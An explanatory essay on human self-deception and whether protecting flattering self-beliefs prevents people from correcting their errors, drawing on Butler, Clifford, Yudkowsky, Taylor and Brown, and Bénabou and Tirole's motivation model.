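# Self-deception and the correction of error

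## What self-deception is and what correcting an error requires

Self-deception is holding a false belief against the evidence one has, because of a desire or an emotion, while believing that one is judging fairly. People deceive themselves about spouses, children and illnesses, and very often about their own ability, character, conduct or prospects. A favourable self-belief is a belief that one of these last four is good. Since Joseph Butler preached on self-deception in the 1720s, philosophers have worried that people who protect such beliefs become unable to find out what they are doing wrong. Some psychologists reply that a mildly flattering view of oneself does more good than harm.

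Almost every part of the definition of self-deception is controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) starts with a minimal definition, in which a motive or emotion leads someone to hold a false belief despite contrary evidence, and her behaviour may suggest that she is partly aware of the truth. Critics such as the philosopher Richard Holton also require that she believe she is treating the evidence fairly. Holton pointed out that a person might cheerfully admit to ignoring data that threaten a belief she cherishes. It seems wrong to call her deceived, because she is not mistaken about herself.

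The Encyclopedia describes a student, Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology. She never looks at her quiz and test results because, she says, she knows she missed nothing. When her teacher tries to talk to her after class about her poor grades, she hurries off. She ignores an email whose subject line mentions her class performance. She dreads facing any of this, though she appears calm. Her case has every part of the definition: a false belief, some evidence against it, an emotion that keeps her from following up on that evidence, and a conviction that she knows how she did. Philosophers disagree about whether Ellen must secretly know the truth or need only suspect it, but the definition requires neither.

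People ordinarily use the term more loosely than this. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2024), in *Self-Deception*, gave 304 people short stories about characters who looked at lopsided evidence, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 whether each was a case of self-deception. When a motive explained the lopsidedness, ratings were about 5 points higher than when the cause was an unmotivated bias, and about 10 points higher than when it was an outside accident. But even without a motive, the average rating did not fall below the midpoint of the scale. So in everyday speech a motive strengthens the case for calling something self-deception but isn't required. A definition that requires one is therefore partly a stipulation, though a useful one because the neighbouring states affect correction differently.

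### Neighbouring states

A false belief that has no motive behind it is an honest error. If the school had sent Ellen another student's marks by mistake, she could be just as wrong about her biology without deceiving herself. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, thinks that a motive is not enough. He imagines a friend who brags about being great at his job when we have watched him fail at it, and asks what entitles us to call him self-deceived and not merely foolish. He answers that the friend's behaviour must have the function of misleading him. If a desire only causes someone to misread the data, he has made a mistake, much like a person who sincerely reports that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Many philosophers do count a motivated misreading as self-deception, and so does the working definition.

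Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, distinguishes wishful thinking from self-deception on the grounds that the wishful thinker has the motive but typically has no compelling evidence against her belief. In the first week of term, Ellen would be thinking wishfully, because she is sure she has a gift for biology only because she wants one. The quizzes then give her evidence against that belief, even if she keeps it.

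Overconfidence is rating one's ability or prospects higher than they are, whatever the cause. A student who overrates herself because the early quizzes were easy is overconfident, and a fair look at a harder quiz may correct her view. Van Leeuwen also distinguishes a general tendency to think too well of oneself, which is not driven by any particular desire and does not involve Ellen's inner tension. A study that finds inflated self-ratings therefore does not by itself show self-deception. Philosophy Talk's *Why Self-Deception Research Hasn't Made Much Progress* suggests that a well-known dispute among psychologists in the 1990s over whether self-deception helps or harms people may have arisen because the two camps were measuring different mental states under the same name.

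On the usual account, a liar asserts what she believes to be false. If Ellen had read her marks and told her parents they were fine, she would be lying, and she could correct course whenever she liked because she would still know the truth. Most philosophers hold that people can't deceive themselves by lying to themselves, because they already disbelieve what they would be asserting. Krstić (2023) disagrees in *Lying to others, lying to yourself, and literal self-deception*, arguing that a self-deceiver need not replace one belief with another and may only raise her confidence in something she already half accepts.

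Wilful ignorance is the hardest related concept to distinguish from Ellen's case, because so much of what she does is avoidance. *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception* describes a man called Burke whose symptoms point either to a harmless condition or to an incurable and mostly fatal one. Burke avoids the doctor because he would rather not know. He suspects the worst, as his evidence supports, and could easily explain his strategy to a friend. Ellen could not do the same, because, Lynch argues, becoming fully aware that her confidence was unwarranted would end the self-deception. On Lynch's account, the wilfully ignorant avoid evidence, while self-deceivers keep a belief despite evidence they have already met.

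Ellen has some evidence about her grades even though she has not seen a single mark. Lynch observes that nobody can avoid unwelcome evidence without some hint of where it lies, and whatever supplied the hint is itself evidence. Ellen's teacher keeps trying to talk to her about her grades, which is a fairly strong hint. Lynch also allows that self-deception comes in degrees, depending on how far someone's confidence exceeds what her evidence supports. On that view, Ellen is self-deceived even if she has only the teacher's manner and a subject line to go on, because these justify at least a suspicion, and she claims to be certain. Lynch adds that avoiding a question can turn into self-deception when someone explains away the little she knows and ends up believing the comfortable answer.

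### Four steps, and how each can fail

Error correction takes four steps: noticing that something went wrong, finding the cause, revising the belief at fault, and changing what one does. Failing at any step leaves the mistake in place.

Ellen, as the Encyclopedia describes her, never gets as far as noticing. Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, describes four ways, taken from the philosopher Alfred Mele, that a desire can bias how a person handles evidence. Two of them apply at this stage. A person may gather evidence selectively, passing over unwelcome evidence that is easy to find, or she may attend selectively to evidence she already has. Ellen gathers evidence selectively when she leaves the email unopened. She would be attending selectively if she glanced at a marked quiz and remembered only the question she got right.

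Suppose Ellen does open the email and learns that she has failed three quizzes. She can still deceive herself by Mele's other two routes. She can misread the contrary evidence as weak or irrelevant, by deciding that the quizzes were badly worded, or misread it as support, by deciding that the teacher wants to see her because teachers take an interest in promising students. Van Leeuwen describes a man who is drunk most nights but treats those nights as the exceptions. Ellen can likewise dismiss the three failures as exceptions, each the result of a bad day. Any of these explanations might be true, which is part of their appeal. But if they are false, she will put her effort into the wrong remedy, such as going to bed earlier before quizzes when she has not learned the material.

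Finding the right cause does not guarantee that the belief will change. Ellen may accept that she did not know the material but decide that being good at biology was never about remembering things. Van Leeuwen reports a model on which someone who does badly on a history test quietly drops history from his idea of what it takes to be erudite. A person can also concede the evidence against a belief and openly keep it. Elga (2003), in *On overrating oneself... and knowing it*, tells of a friend, Daria, who agreed that the studies he showed her were strong evidence against astrology and that she had nothing comparable on the other side. She went on believing in it exactly as before because the belief made her happy. Elga treats this as self-deception, but it falls just outside the working definition because Daria does not pretend to follow the evidence.

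A person may sincerely revise a belief and still act on the old one. After reading the psychological literature on how people overrate themselves, Elga concluded that he probably did so too. The conclusion lasted only while he thought about it in his office. Once he had dinner to make or a paper to write, it had no effect. He describes himself as moving between a reflective state, in which he takes the bias into account, and an everyday one, in which he does not. A student like that could admit to her teacher that she is failing and then spend the evening as though she were not. Van Leeuwen's examples of the damage from self-deception also concern conduct. A parent who wrongly thinks his son is good at maths does not hire a tutor, and a man who wrongly thinks he listens well goes on not listening to his partner.

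Sometimes people instead act as if something is true while believing it is not. The Encyclopedia discusses a cancer specialist, Dr Androvna, who believes she does not have cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters, as if saying goodbye. Mele's explanation is that she also believes there is a significant chance she is ill. If he is right, a person can hold a protected belief and still have enough doubt to take some of the precautions that the truth would call for. It is unclear how often this happens, and Ellen's doubts only make her run faster.

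### Kinds of protection

A protective policy is any arrangement that shields favourable self-beliefs from contrary evidence. It may be a rule somebody adopts or a standing disposition nobody chose. Sullivan-Bissett gives an example of a deliberate arrangement that protects a belief about a child, though the same method can protect beliefs about oneself. A parent who wants to believe that her son is a genius puts his old certificates on the fridge, leaves his glowing early reports lying around, hides the recent ones in a drawer, and makes sure she will forget having done so, so that she later reasons well but from rigged evidence.

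Most protection is less organised. Van Leeuwen compares self-deception to bad posture, which nobody intends but which people can notice in themselves and work on. Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, takes the middle position that self-deceivers bring about their condition through intentional actions, but without intending to deceive themselves. This fits Ellen, who means to leave the room and ignore the email but need not mean to fool herself.

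Someone who deliberately makes a rule for herself could in principle limit it, for instance by applying it to exams and never to her driving. But the rule also has to escape her notice. The philosopher Herbert Fingarette thought that self-deceivers manage this with a "self-covering" policy, in which they avoid spelling out some fact about themselves and also avoid spelling out that they are avoiding it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* questions how anyone could keep to such a policy without coming to suspect that she has it. A disposition needs no secret planning, but it also has no author to set its limits.

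Protection also varies in strength. Someone who discounts contrary evidence gives it less weight than it deserves, while someone who shields a belief completely gives the evidence no weight or avoids encountering it. Suppose Ellen starts out thinking the odds are 9 to 1 that she is doing well, and that a failed quiz is four times as likely if she is doing badly as if she is doing well. If she weighs the results fairly, she divides her odds by 4 after each failure, and after two failures she concludes that she is probably doing badly. If she discounts the failures and divides by only 1.5, she needs six to reach that conclusion. If she shields the belief completely, she divides by 1 and never reaches it.

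Discounting at a fixed rate therefore delays correction but does not prevent it, as long as she keeps getting results and sees them. But she may discount more heavily as she gets better at making excuses. Suppose she divides her odds by 1.5 after the first failure, then by 1.25, then by 1.125, halving the amount above 1 each time. Her odds then never drop below about 3.8 to 1, however many quizzes she fails, so she keeps the belief even though she gives every result some weight.

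### Why beliefs about oneself are a special case

Elga asks readers to imagine learning that people overestimate how long they spend in elevators. Anyone convinced of this would lower her own estimate at once, almost involuntarily. Learning that people overrate their own abilities has no comparable effect. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* describes a 2024 study which found that even tournament chess players keep overrating themselves after years of precise, public feedback on their skill.

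Part of the explanation is surely that people don't mind being wrong about elevators. Another part is that a person's favourable self-beliefs usually include the belief that she judges things well, herself included. In experiments that Elga cites, psychologists told people about the general tendency to self-inflation. The subjects agreed that others had it but maintained that their own self-ratings were realistic or too modest. They had received higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well they reason rather than about the trait they were rating, and they assessed it with the same judgement it called into question. Elga compares this news to a pilot's learning in mid-flight that altimeters tend to read high. The pilot should lower his estimate of his altitude, and he can do so because he doesn't have to rely on the altimeter to judge whether altimeters are reliable. Someone assessing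 her own judgement alone is in a worse position, because she has to use that judgement to assess it.

Ellen holds both sorts of belief. She thinks she is good at biology, and she thinks she can tell how a test went without looking at the result. Protecting the first belief harms her learning in only one subject. The second belief gives her a reason not to look at her results in any subject, and those results are her only way to check whether it is true.

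### The dispute

Butler thought that self-deceit corrupts conscience and so removes a person's means of reform. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford feared that believing on insufficient evidence makes people credulous in general, and the philosopher Marcia Baron feared that self-deception gradually corrodes the processes by which they form beliefs. All three give reasons to think that a policy of protective self-deception prevents people from correcting their errors. But the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown associate positive illusions, which are mildly inflated views of oneself, one's control over events or one's future, with happiness, persistence and productive work. This suggests that the policy may do more good than harm. The philosopher Mike Martin holds that many cases are isolated and fairly harmless, so the damage can be contained, while Amélie Rorty, who was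 otherwise rather friendly to self-deception, thought its habits tend to spread. Another objection is that nobody can adopt the policy knowingly, because a strategy one recognises as deceitful seems bound to fail. If so, nobody could choose the policy even if its benefits outweighed its harms, though those benefits might still be a reason to leave an existing disposition alone.

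## The case that protecting flattering beliefs defeats correction

### Partial judgement

Butler based his sermon *Upon Self-Deceit* (1726) on the biblical story of King David, who slept with another man's wife and had her husband killed. Nearly a year later, the prophet Nathan told David about a rich man with many flocks who had taken a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David angrily declared that the rich man should die, and Nathan answered that David was that man. Butler thought it astonishing that David seemed to have felt no remorse before Nathan came. David's moral standards were sound, since he condemned a much smaller cruelty as soon as he heard of it, but he had failed to apply them to himself.

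Butler assumes that people discover and mend their moral faults through conscience, which he calls the guide of life, and he argues that self-deceit damages conscience itself. In ordinary wickedness, selfishness affects mainly a person's temper and passions, so a thief can know that he is doing wrong. In self-deceit it also affects his judgement, which he needs to find out that anything is wrong. Butler concludes that self-deceivers are "fortified on every side against conviction" while the condition lasts. He says that people who insist on being wicked would do better to be wicked from common passions than from self-deceit.

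Butler argues that thinking harder does not much help someone who deceives himself, because he reflects on what he has done in order to find excuses for it. He can hear someone denounce a vice he has, agree with every word and assume that the criticism is about somebody else. More recently, the philosopher Hugh LaFollette has blamed most of the wrongs people do one another on a failure to reflect on themselves often, honestly and rigorously. *Ignorance, Humility and Vice* examines his view sympathetically. If Butler is right, frequent reflection achieves little unless it is also honest.

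Butler's sermon contains much of the reply to this argument. He says that the more self-deceived people are, the harder they are to convince of their faults. Some misjudge everything that concerns themselves, but others go wrong only about a favourite passion, such as ambition. He also thinks that people nearly always keep some suspicion of the truth. Those who are running through a fortune, for example, avoid looking at their accounts because they know roughly what they would find. People can use that suspicion to decide where to look, so Butler recommends asking what an enemy who knew you well would accuse you of, and then examining that part of your conduct. This advice would be pointless if self-deceit made correction impossible. His argument therefore supports only the conclusion that people can't correct a fault while their partiality to themselves hides it completely. How much that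 partiality usually hides, and whether a suspicion really survives, are empirical questions, which Butler answered from his own observation of people.

Florence Foster Jenkins, a New York socialite, is a good example of partiality confined to one subject. She gave recitals from the 1920s to the 1940s, believing she was an accomplished soprano. The last was at Carnegie Hall, where the audience roared with laughter. She was a capable pianist and could judge other people's performances well, but she surrounded herself with flatterers and put her terrible reviews down to professional jealousy. MacKenzie, in *Self-Deception as a Moral Failure* (2022), thinks Butler's talk of a corrupted character is too heavy-handed for someone whose self-deception was so limited and did no great moral harm.

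Still, Jenkins went on singing badly for decades, and singing was what she cared about. MacKenzie argues that this is typical. People deceive themselves about their relationships, children and characters, and hardly ever about trivial things such as their socks, because self-deception protects them from painful truths, and a truth is painful only to someone who values its opposite. So even if the damage stays within one subject, that subject is likely to be one the person most wanted to get right.

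### Habit

Clifford thought the damage spreads from one subject to others. Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876* recounts that Clifford presented his argument in 1876 to the Metaphysical Society, a Victorian debating club, and that Matthew Arnold responded sharply and William James replied twenty years later in his essay "The Will to Believe".

*The Ethics of Belief* (Clifford, 1877) opens with a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea. His ship is old, was not well built and has often needed repairs. He has doubts about its safety and thinks he ought to pay for an overhaul. Then he reminds himself that it has survived many storms, decides to trust in Providence, and dismisses his suspicions about the builders. He sincerely believes the ship is safe by the time it sails, but it sinks and he collects the insurance.

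Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe what he did on the evidence he had. This judgement about blame doesn't show that the shipowner had lost the ability to discover his mistake. Clifford relies on psychological claims for that. He says that every belief, however trivial, prepares the mind to accept others like it, and that each time people believe something for unworthy reasons, they weaken their power to doubt and to weigh evidence fairly, until they become credulous. He compares this to a theft that may hurt nobody through the loss of money but still makes the thief dishonest. If these claims are true, a man who talks himself into trusting a ship will also become worse at checking his beliefs about his cargo, his business partners and himself.

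Clifford considers the objection that the owner could have stayed certain of his ship and had her examined anyway. He agrees that the owner should have done so, but replies that nobody who holds a strong belief, or even wants to hold it, can investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. That is a good reason for the owner not to inspect the ship himself, but he could still hire a surveyor and promise in advance to accept the result. His belief makes this unlikely, because a man who is sure that his ship is sound sees little point in paying for a survey.

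The claim about habit is empirical, and Clifford supports it only with the comparison to theft. Martin's reply that many self-deceptions are isolated is also empirical, and Jenkins's sound judgement of other musicians is at least one case in its favour. Rorty gave a reason to expect self-deception to spread to some extent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought that many self-deceptive responses are useful only because they are automatic and undiscriminating, and a person can't easily confine a response that she doesn't monitor. But Galeotti, in *The Attribution of Responsibility to Self-Deceivers*, holds that circumstances do more than character to trigger self-deception. If so, someone who deceived himself about a ship because of financial pressure might reason normally once the pressure ended.

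"Credulous" also describes only half of what self-deceivers do. Jenkins believed her flatterers too easily, but she was extremely suspicious of her critics. People who protect a belief accept too little evidence for it and demand too much against it. Practice at this might make someone like Jenkins better at finding excuses on other subjects, or only about her singing. Clifford gives no reason to expect the first result over the second.

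Clifford has a more persuasive argument about other people. If a man believes things because they are comforting, his friends learn that he doesn't much care whether they tell him the truth, and they start telling him comforting things. Clifford imagines him living in a "cloud-castle of sweet illusions" with neighbours who are ready to deceive him. Even if the man reasons as well as before, he can lose the corrections his friends might have offered on any subject. Jenkins's flatterers deprived her of correction in much the same way, at least about music.

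### Agency

Even if the shipowner never becomes credulous and his friends remain frank with him about everything else, he may still be unable to change the one thing he deceives himself about. To change their conduct because it is wrong, people have to recognise what they are doing and that it is wrong. People who deceive themselves about their conduct do not recognise this, so while the deception lasts, they can neither take responsibility for what they do nor set out to change it.

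The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes versions of this argument to several philosophers. Elizabeth Linehan holds that people have a duty to examine the beliefs that guide their actions, and that the duty grows with the harm those actions might do others. Baron thinks that self-deception reduces a person's capacity for self-scrutiny and change. Kathie Jenni adds that self-deceivers may be negligent, because they keep themselves ignorant of their circumstances and the likely results of their actions. The Encyclopedia borrows an example from Annette Barnes, in which a mother persuades herself that her husband is not abusing their daughter because she cannot bear to think of him as a monster. As long as she believes this, she has no reason to intervene. A parent who mistreats a child and thinks of himself as firm but fair is in the same position, though his belief is about himself.

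The argument is valid, and its first premise is true almost by definition, partly because it covers so little. It rules out only deliberate change made for the right reason, and people also change in other ways. For example, a doctor who wrongly thinks he listens well might work at a clinic that introduces longer appointments and a list of questions he must ask every patient. His patients would then get a proper hearing, even though he had admitted nothing and skipped the first three steps of correction. But because he never found out what was wrong, he would be unlikely to make a similar change at home, and he might drop the list as soon as the clinic let him.

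The same argument would apply to anyone who fails to see a fault, whatever the reason. In *Vices of inattention* (2003), Jenni distinguishes self-deception from simple inattention, in which people betray commitments they really hold because they never think about the relevant part of their lives. Inattention prevents deliberate change just as effectively while it lasts. But when somebody points the fault out, an inattentive person has no particular motive to resist, whereas Barnes's mother has a powerful one.

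Julie Kirsch replies to Baron that self-deception need not make someone less autonomous on balance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she suggests that a person who cares more about happiness than truth, and who deceives herself to escape crippling anxiety, may be expressing her autonomy. Even if Kirsch is right about autonomy, the argument about correction could still hold, since someone can freely choose to live in a way that keeps her from finding out her mistakes. Kirsch's reply would bear on correction if the person had been too anxious to act on the truth anyway.

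Galeotti's work suggests another answer. She thinks that people who come out of self-deception usually recognise that they have fooled themselves, and feel regret and shame. They can't do much about it while it is happening, but afterwards they can take precautions, such as binding themselves in advance or working on their characters. On this view self-deception delays correction, and a person may even learn something from one episode that helps her before the next. Whether self-deceivers usually do come out of it is an empirical matter, and some presumably die still deceived. Delay can also do great harm. Clifford's shipowner could have learned something only after his passengers had drowned, and the mother's daughter suffers for as long as the deception lasts.

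### Spread

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, gives a different reason to doubt that people can contain a protected belief. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), he imagines falsely telling a geologist that a pebble came from a certain beach. The geologist may see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock or not worn enough, and a liar who knows little about pebbles can't predict which detail will expose the lie. Similarly, a man who lies about having been on a business trip then has to invent a confidential client, and after that a reason why nobody can ring his boss.

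Two days later, in *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky applied this to lies that people tell themselves. Someone believes there is a dragon in his garage, and a friend asks for evidence. He has none, so he must either give up the belief or reject the request. If he is determined to keep the belief, he may end up denying that beliefs need evidence at all. Yudkowsky thinks creationists have followed a similar path, from rejecting particular facts about living things to rejecting the theory that explains them, and then to misdescribing what scientists mean by a theory. He objects to false beliefs that people think they have to protect, and doesn't consider a false belief crippling if its owner drops it when she discovers the mistake.

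The argument's first premise is that facts are connected, so a false belief conflicts with some true ones. A person who protects a false belief will sooner or later meet some of those truths, and each time she will reject the truth to keep the belief. Eventually she will have to reject general rules about evidence, which she needs for every other subject. The conclusion is that protecting one false belief destroys her ability to correct any of her beliefs.

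It is hard to deny that facts are connected, but the other premises are empirical claims about what people encounter and how they respond. If Ellen decides that tests never measure what anyone knows, she can't learn from her chemistry marks either. But she could instead blame her biology teacher for writing bad quizzes and still learn as much as ever from her chemistry marks. Jenkins did much the same when she accused her critics of jealousy. Yudkowsky is right that exempting dragons from the usual rules is another piece of bad reasoning, but the exemption does no direct damage to anyone's beliefs about cars. A local excuse may stop being plausible, though. If three different biology teachers fail Ellen, she will find it harder to blame the quizzes and will be more tempted to conclude that tests mean nothing.

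The connections between facts can also help correction. In the first of the two essays, they expose the liar, because he keeps meeting facts that he forgot to account for. A self-deceiver meets them too, and each is another chance to give up the belief. Suppose Ellen has a one in ten chance of giving up her belief each time she meets such a fact, regardless of her earlier excuses. After twenty such facts, the probability that she still holds the belief is about 12 per cent. If she does, however, she has made twenty excuses and may believe all of them. Under these assumptions, most people who protect a belief would eventually lose it, while a minority would end up much worse off than when they began. The minority would be larger if making excuses became easier with practice.

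Yudkowsky concedes that not all lies spin out of control and that some connections between facts are much stronger than others. One reader objected that even the pebble in his example could be the same under a very different law of gravity, because other forces hold it together. Many favourable self-beliefs are just as weakly connected to anything a person could check. Butler noticed that self-deceit has the most scope where a duty has no fixed limits. People can generally tell whether they have committed theft, but nobody can say exactly where strictness ends and oppression begins. Similarly, a man who wrongly thinks he is solvent has to explain away his bank statements, while one who wrongly thinks he is generous can accept every figure and decide that he gave plenty. His belief is unlikely to corrupt his reasoning about anything else, but for the same reason he is unlikely to discover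 that it is false.

Yudkowsky argues elsewhere that a person can't choose sensibly when to be biased without first finding out the truth, which counts against trying to protect only vague and harmless beliefs.

### Faults that hide themselves

Jenkins could keep her mistake within one subject because her musical judgement was otherwise good. A mistake is less likely to stay within one subject when the fault lies in a person's judgement itself. The philosopher Quassim Cassam calls some intellectual vices "stealthy", meaning that they tend to prevent their owners from noticing them. A closed-minded woman could discover her fault by taking seriously the people who point it out, but she doesn't, because she is closed-minded. A forgetful person, by contrast, usually learns of the fault from missed appointments and has little difficulty believing the evidence.

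People need certain abilities to detect faults in their own thinking, and some faults consist in lacking one of those abilities. That is a conceptual point, but which traits are faults of this kind, and how completely they block detection, has to be established trait by trait. Cassam holds that all intellectual vices obstruct knowledge, and that this is what makes them vices. Dolin (2025), in *Against obstructivism*, objects that some vices can be present passively without obstructing anything. If Dolin is right, the fact that a trait is a vice doesn't show that it blocks its own detection.

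Complacency plausibly keeps people from correcting their errors. *On Complacency* (2006) describes it as a gradual drift into easy satisfaction with one's own efforts and accomplishments, and argues that it is harder to recognise than cruelty or dishonesty, which lead to distinctive kinds of bad behaviour. A cruel man might later be ashamed of particular things he did, but a complacent man has mostly left things undone, and he has no reason to review his efforts because he is satisfied with them.

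Butler proposed a remedy for faults of this kind that does not require noticing them. He argued that partiality towards oneself is so nearly universal that everyone should assume he has a great deal of it until strict observation gives him a particular reason to think otherwise. Someone who has never caught himself at it should be more worried than other people, because he has probably been missing it. Even a person who cannot detect the fault in himself can therefore infer that he is likely to have it, though he may exempt himself, as the subjects did in the experiments Elga cites. A closed-minded person might do better by writing down her predictions and counting how many come true, but she would have to decide beforehand what counted as a miss, or she could explain each one away.

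## The case that flattering beliefs are worth their cost

### Happiness and persistence

Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, argued that most healthy people have positive illusions about themselves, their control over events and their future. They disagreed with the many twentieth-century psychologists who thought that a healthy mind sees itself accurately. After reviewing a large body of research, they concluded that people with these illusions tend to be happier, to care more for others and to work more productively than people who see themselves as they are.

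Taylor and Brown's evidence that these beliefs are illusions varies in strength. Most drivers can be better than average. If nine drivers have had no accidents and a tenth has had ten, nine of the ten are better than average. So when most drivers rate themselves above average, it does not quite follow, as Taylor and Brown claim, that some must be wrong. They also cite a more convincing study, in which observers watched students work on a group task and rated each one for warmth, friendliness and assertiveness. The students rated themselves more highly than the observers did. Moderately depressed people came closer to the observers' view of them, which suggested to Taylor and Brown that accuracy about oneself goes with distress more than with health.

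The evidence on happiness is mostly correlational, as they acknowledge, and happy people may think well of themselves because they are happy. One experiment they describe gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave people a task, arranged for some to succeed and others to fail, and led them to attribute the result either to themselves or to the task. People felt better after a success if they credited themselves, and less bad after a failure if they blamed the task. The experiment measured only their mood soon afterwards. It also suggests how such comfort could interfere with correction, since someone who blames the task for every failure has no reason to look for the cause in herself.

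Flattering beliefs seem to help people persist without shielding them as much from the facts. Taylor and Brown cite studies in which people with a high opinion of themselves worked longer and harder, and they suggest that this effort makes flattering beliefs partly come true. One study compared children who felt in control of a task with children who felt helpless, although both groups had performed equally well. After failing, the children who felt in control concentrated on ways to overcome the difficulty and hardly seemed to recognise that they had failed. They must have noticed that something hadn't worked, because they looked for another way, but they didn't draw a conclusion about their ability. Such confidence helps people correct errors, though it can also lead them to waste time. Some studies found that people with high self-esteem persist longest at unsolvable problems, while others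 found that they are the readiest to stop once they have the option.

Taylor and Brown's explanation of how people keep their illusions is harder to reconcile with the correction of error. Friends and colleagues soften their criticism or keep it to themselves. When criticism does get through, people question the critic's motives, forget what she said, or decide that the ability in question doesn't matter much. Even a shock such as failing a test may lower someone's opinion of herself only briefly. When the bad news continues, Taylor and Brown think people admit a weakness but don't let it change their general opinion of themselves. A man might say he is hopeless with money, leave the accounts to his wife and still think well of himself. Taylor and Brown knew of no research on such admissions, and they guessed that people exaggerate their weaknesses to justify avoiding the subject. Even if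 the man exaggerates, his admission is close to the truth and his bills get paid.

They also raised the obvious objection that people who deflect so much criticism would seem to have little reason to grow or change. They answered that people often change because something better attracts them, and that an over-optimistic person is more willing to try it because she underestimates the difficulty. They added that people can escape a mistake without understanding it. A man who does badly at his job may miss the point of every complaint, but come to dislike the work and his boss, and leave. Leaving is about as good as correcting the mistake if the job simply didn't suit him, but if the fault was his own, he will probably have the same problem in his next job.

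In 1994 the personality psychologists Randall Colvin and Jack Block disputed the theory's claim that such illusions promote mental health. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited*, replied that their critics had concentrated on three pages about how common the illusions are, and that the argument about their benefits came in the next section. In 1995 Colvin, Block and David Funder compared people's descriptions of themselves with other people's descriptions of them. Those who flattered themselves tended to have poor social skills and to be less well adjusted. But Taylor and her colleagues (2003), using several measures of self-flattery and several judges of mental health, found that self-enhancers had better mental health and made a better impression on others.

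A 2019 meta-analysis by Michael Dufner and colleagues, which pooled nearly 300 samples, may explain part of the disagreement. People with inflated views of themselves were generally more satisfied with their lives and less depressed. They also made a good impression on strangers, but that advantage disappeared among people who had known them for a long time. The emotional benefit therefore seems fairly well supported, while the social benefit seems to depend on others having little evidence of what the person is like.

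Questionnaires may exaggerate even the first of these benefits. Someone who habitually ticks the highest box will appear both to overrate her abilities and to be very happy, whether or not one affects the other. Taylor and Brown described human thinking as faulty and systematically biased. Thirty years after their article, the blog Replication Index argued that a different picture had emerged.

None of these findings supports large illusions. Roy Baumeister, another psychologist, proposed in 1989 that there is an "optimal margin of illusion", a modest amount of inflation beyond which the dangers outweigh the benefits. The Stanford Center on Longevity, summarising Taylor and Brown's second paper, gives the example of a man who believes he can make the sun rise. Taylor and Brown list more ordinary dangers, such as entering an unsuitable career or failing to prepare for a flood. They don't say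 how much inflation is too much, and they couldn't have worked it out from a correlation found mainly among people who flatter themselves mildly.

Illusions are probably safest when no decision depends on them. Taylor and Brown describe women with breast cancer who believed they could personally stop the disease from returning, even when it was likely to. This belief was associated with good psychological adjustment. It does little harm if a patient keeps going to her check-ups, but it could kill her if she decides she no longer needs them.

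Amélie Rorty defended everyday self-deception in *User-Friendly Self-Deception* (1994). She thought that many forms of it are useful and that people could not get rid of them, so she recommended ambivalence towards it and continued vigilance against falsehood. Her argument supports living with the disposition but gives no reason to adopt self-deception as a rule. Her call for vigilance is also in some tension with her view that many self-deceptive responses work only because they are automatic and undiscriminating, since a person vigilant enough to catch the dangerous ones will presumably interfere with some of the useful ones too.

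The psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett make a stronger claim in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), arguing that humans evolved to have positive illusions because these false beliefs were themselves useful. They start from the presumption that true beliefs help an organism and false ones harm it. Some false beliefs come from a breakdown in the way a mind forms beliefs, and many others are accidents that happen when it is working normally, but McKay and Dennett argue that positive illusions are neither. Wilson and Lynn (2010) disagreed on two points. They thought that adaptive belief systems rely heavily on false beliefs, which they took McKay and Dennett to deny, and that the case for positive illusions as an example is weak. In *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), a reply to their commentators, McKay and Dennett reported that some doubted there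 was any convincing evidence of useful false belief, while others thought its existence so obvious that the original presumption was a straw man. Even if McKay and Dennett are right about positive illusions, a belief that helped people's ancestors to have children may still stop people from finding out what they are doing wrong.

### Motivation

The claim that confidence makes people persist leaves open how much confidence they need. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built a model that gives an answer. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), consider someone who has to decide whether to begin a project, such as writing a book. The work costs her c in effort. The book then succeeds with probability θ, and if it does she gets a benefit of V later on. Like many people, she gives extra weight to whatever she has to put up with today, so at the moment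 of starting she counts later benefits at only a fraction β of their value. When she plans the book in advance, the effort and the reward both lie in the future, and she wants to write it if θV is greater than c. When the day comes, she starts only if βθV is greater than c. (The model also includes ordinary discounting for delay, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Let V be 100, c be 40 and β be 0.6. Judged in advance, the book is worth writing if its chance of success is above 0.40. But on the day, she will start only if she thinks the chance is above about 0.67, because 0.6 × 0.67 × 100 is about 40. If she knows the chance is 0.50, she will put off a book worth writing. If she instead believes the chance is 0.70, she will start. If the true chance is 0.50, she then gains 10 on average, an expected benefit of 50 minus 40 in effort. If the true chance is 0.30, the same belief makes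 her start a book she should have left alone, and she loses 10 on average.

So whether it pays to believe 0.70 depends on the projects she meets. If each has a true chance of either 0.50 or 0.30, she comes out ahead only when more than half have the higher chance. She would do better to vary the inflation. Bénabou and Tirole show that if she could make her later self believe anything she liked, the best belief would be the true chance divided by β. If β is 0.6, a chance of 0.50 becomes 0.83, which is high enough for her to start, while a chance of 0.30 becomes 0.50, which is not. In the model, then, the best inflation is two-thirds if β is 0.6, about a ninth if β is 0.9, and none if she has no bias towards the present. But she has to know the true chance to inflate it correctly, and she won't know it if she has shielded herself from the evidence.

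The false belief also has to last for only part of the project. If she learns the true chance, 0.50, after doing more than a quarter of the work, less than 40 − 10 = 30 in effort remains. Even with her bias, she values the expected reward at 0.6 × 50 = 30, so she carries on. In the model, she can also notice and correct other mistakes, such as a terrible third chapter, as long as she doesn't take them as evidence about her chance of success.

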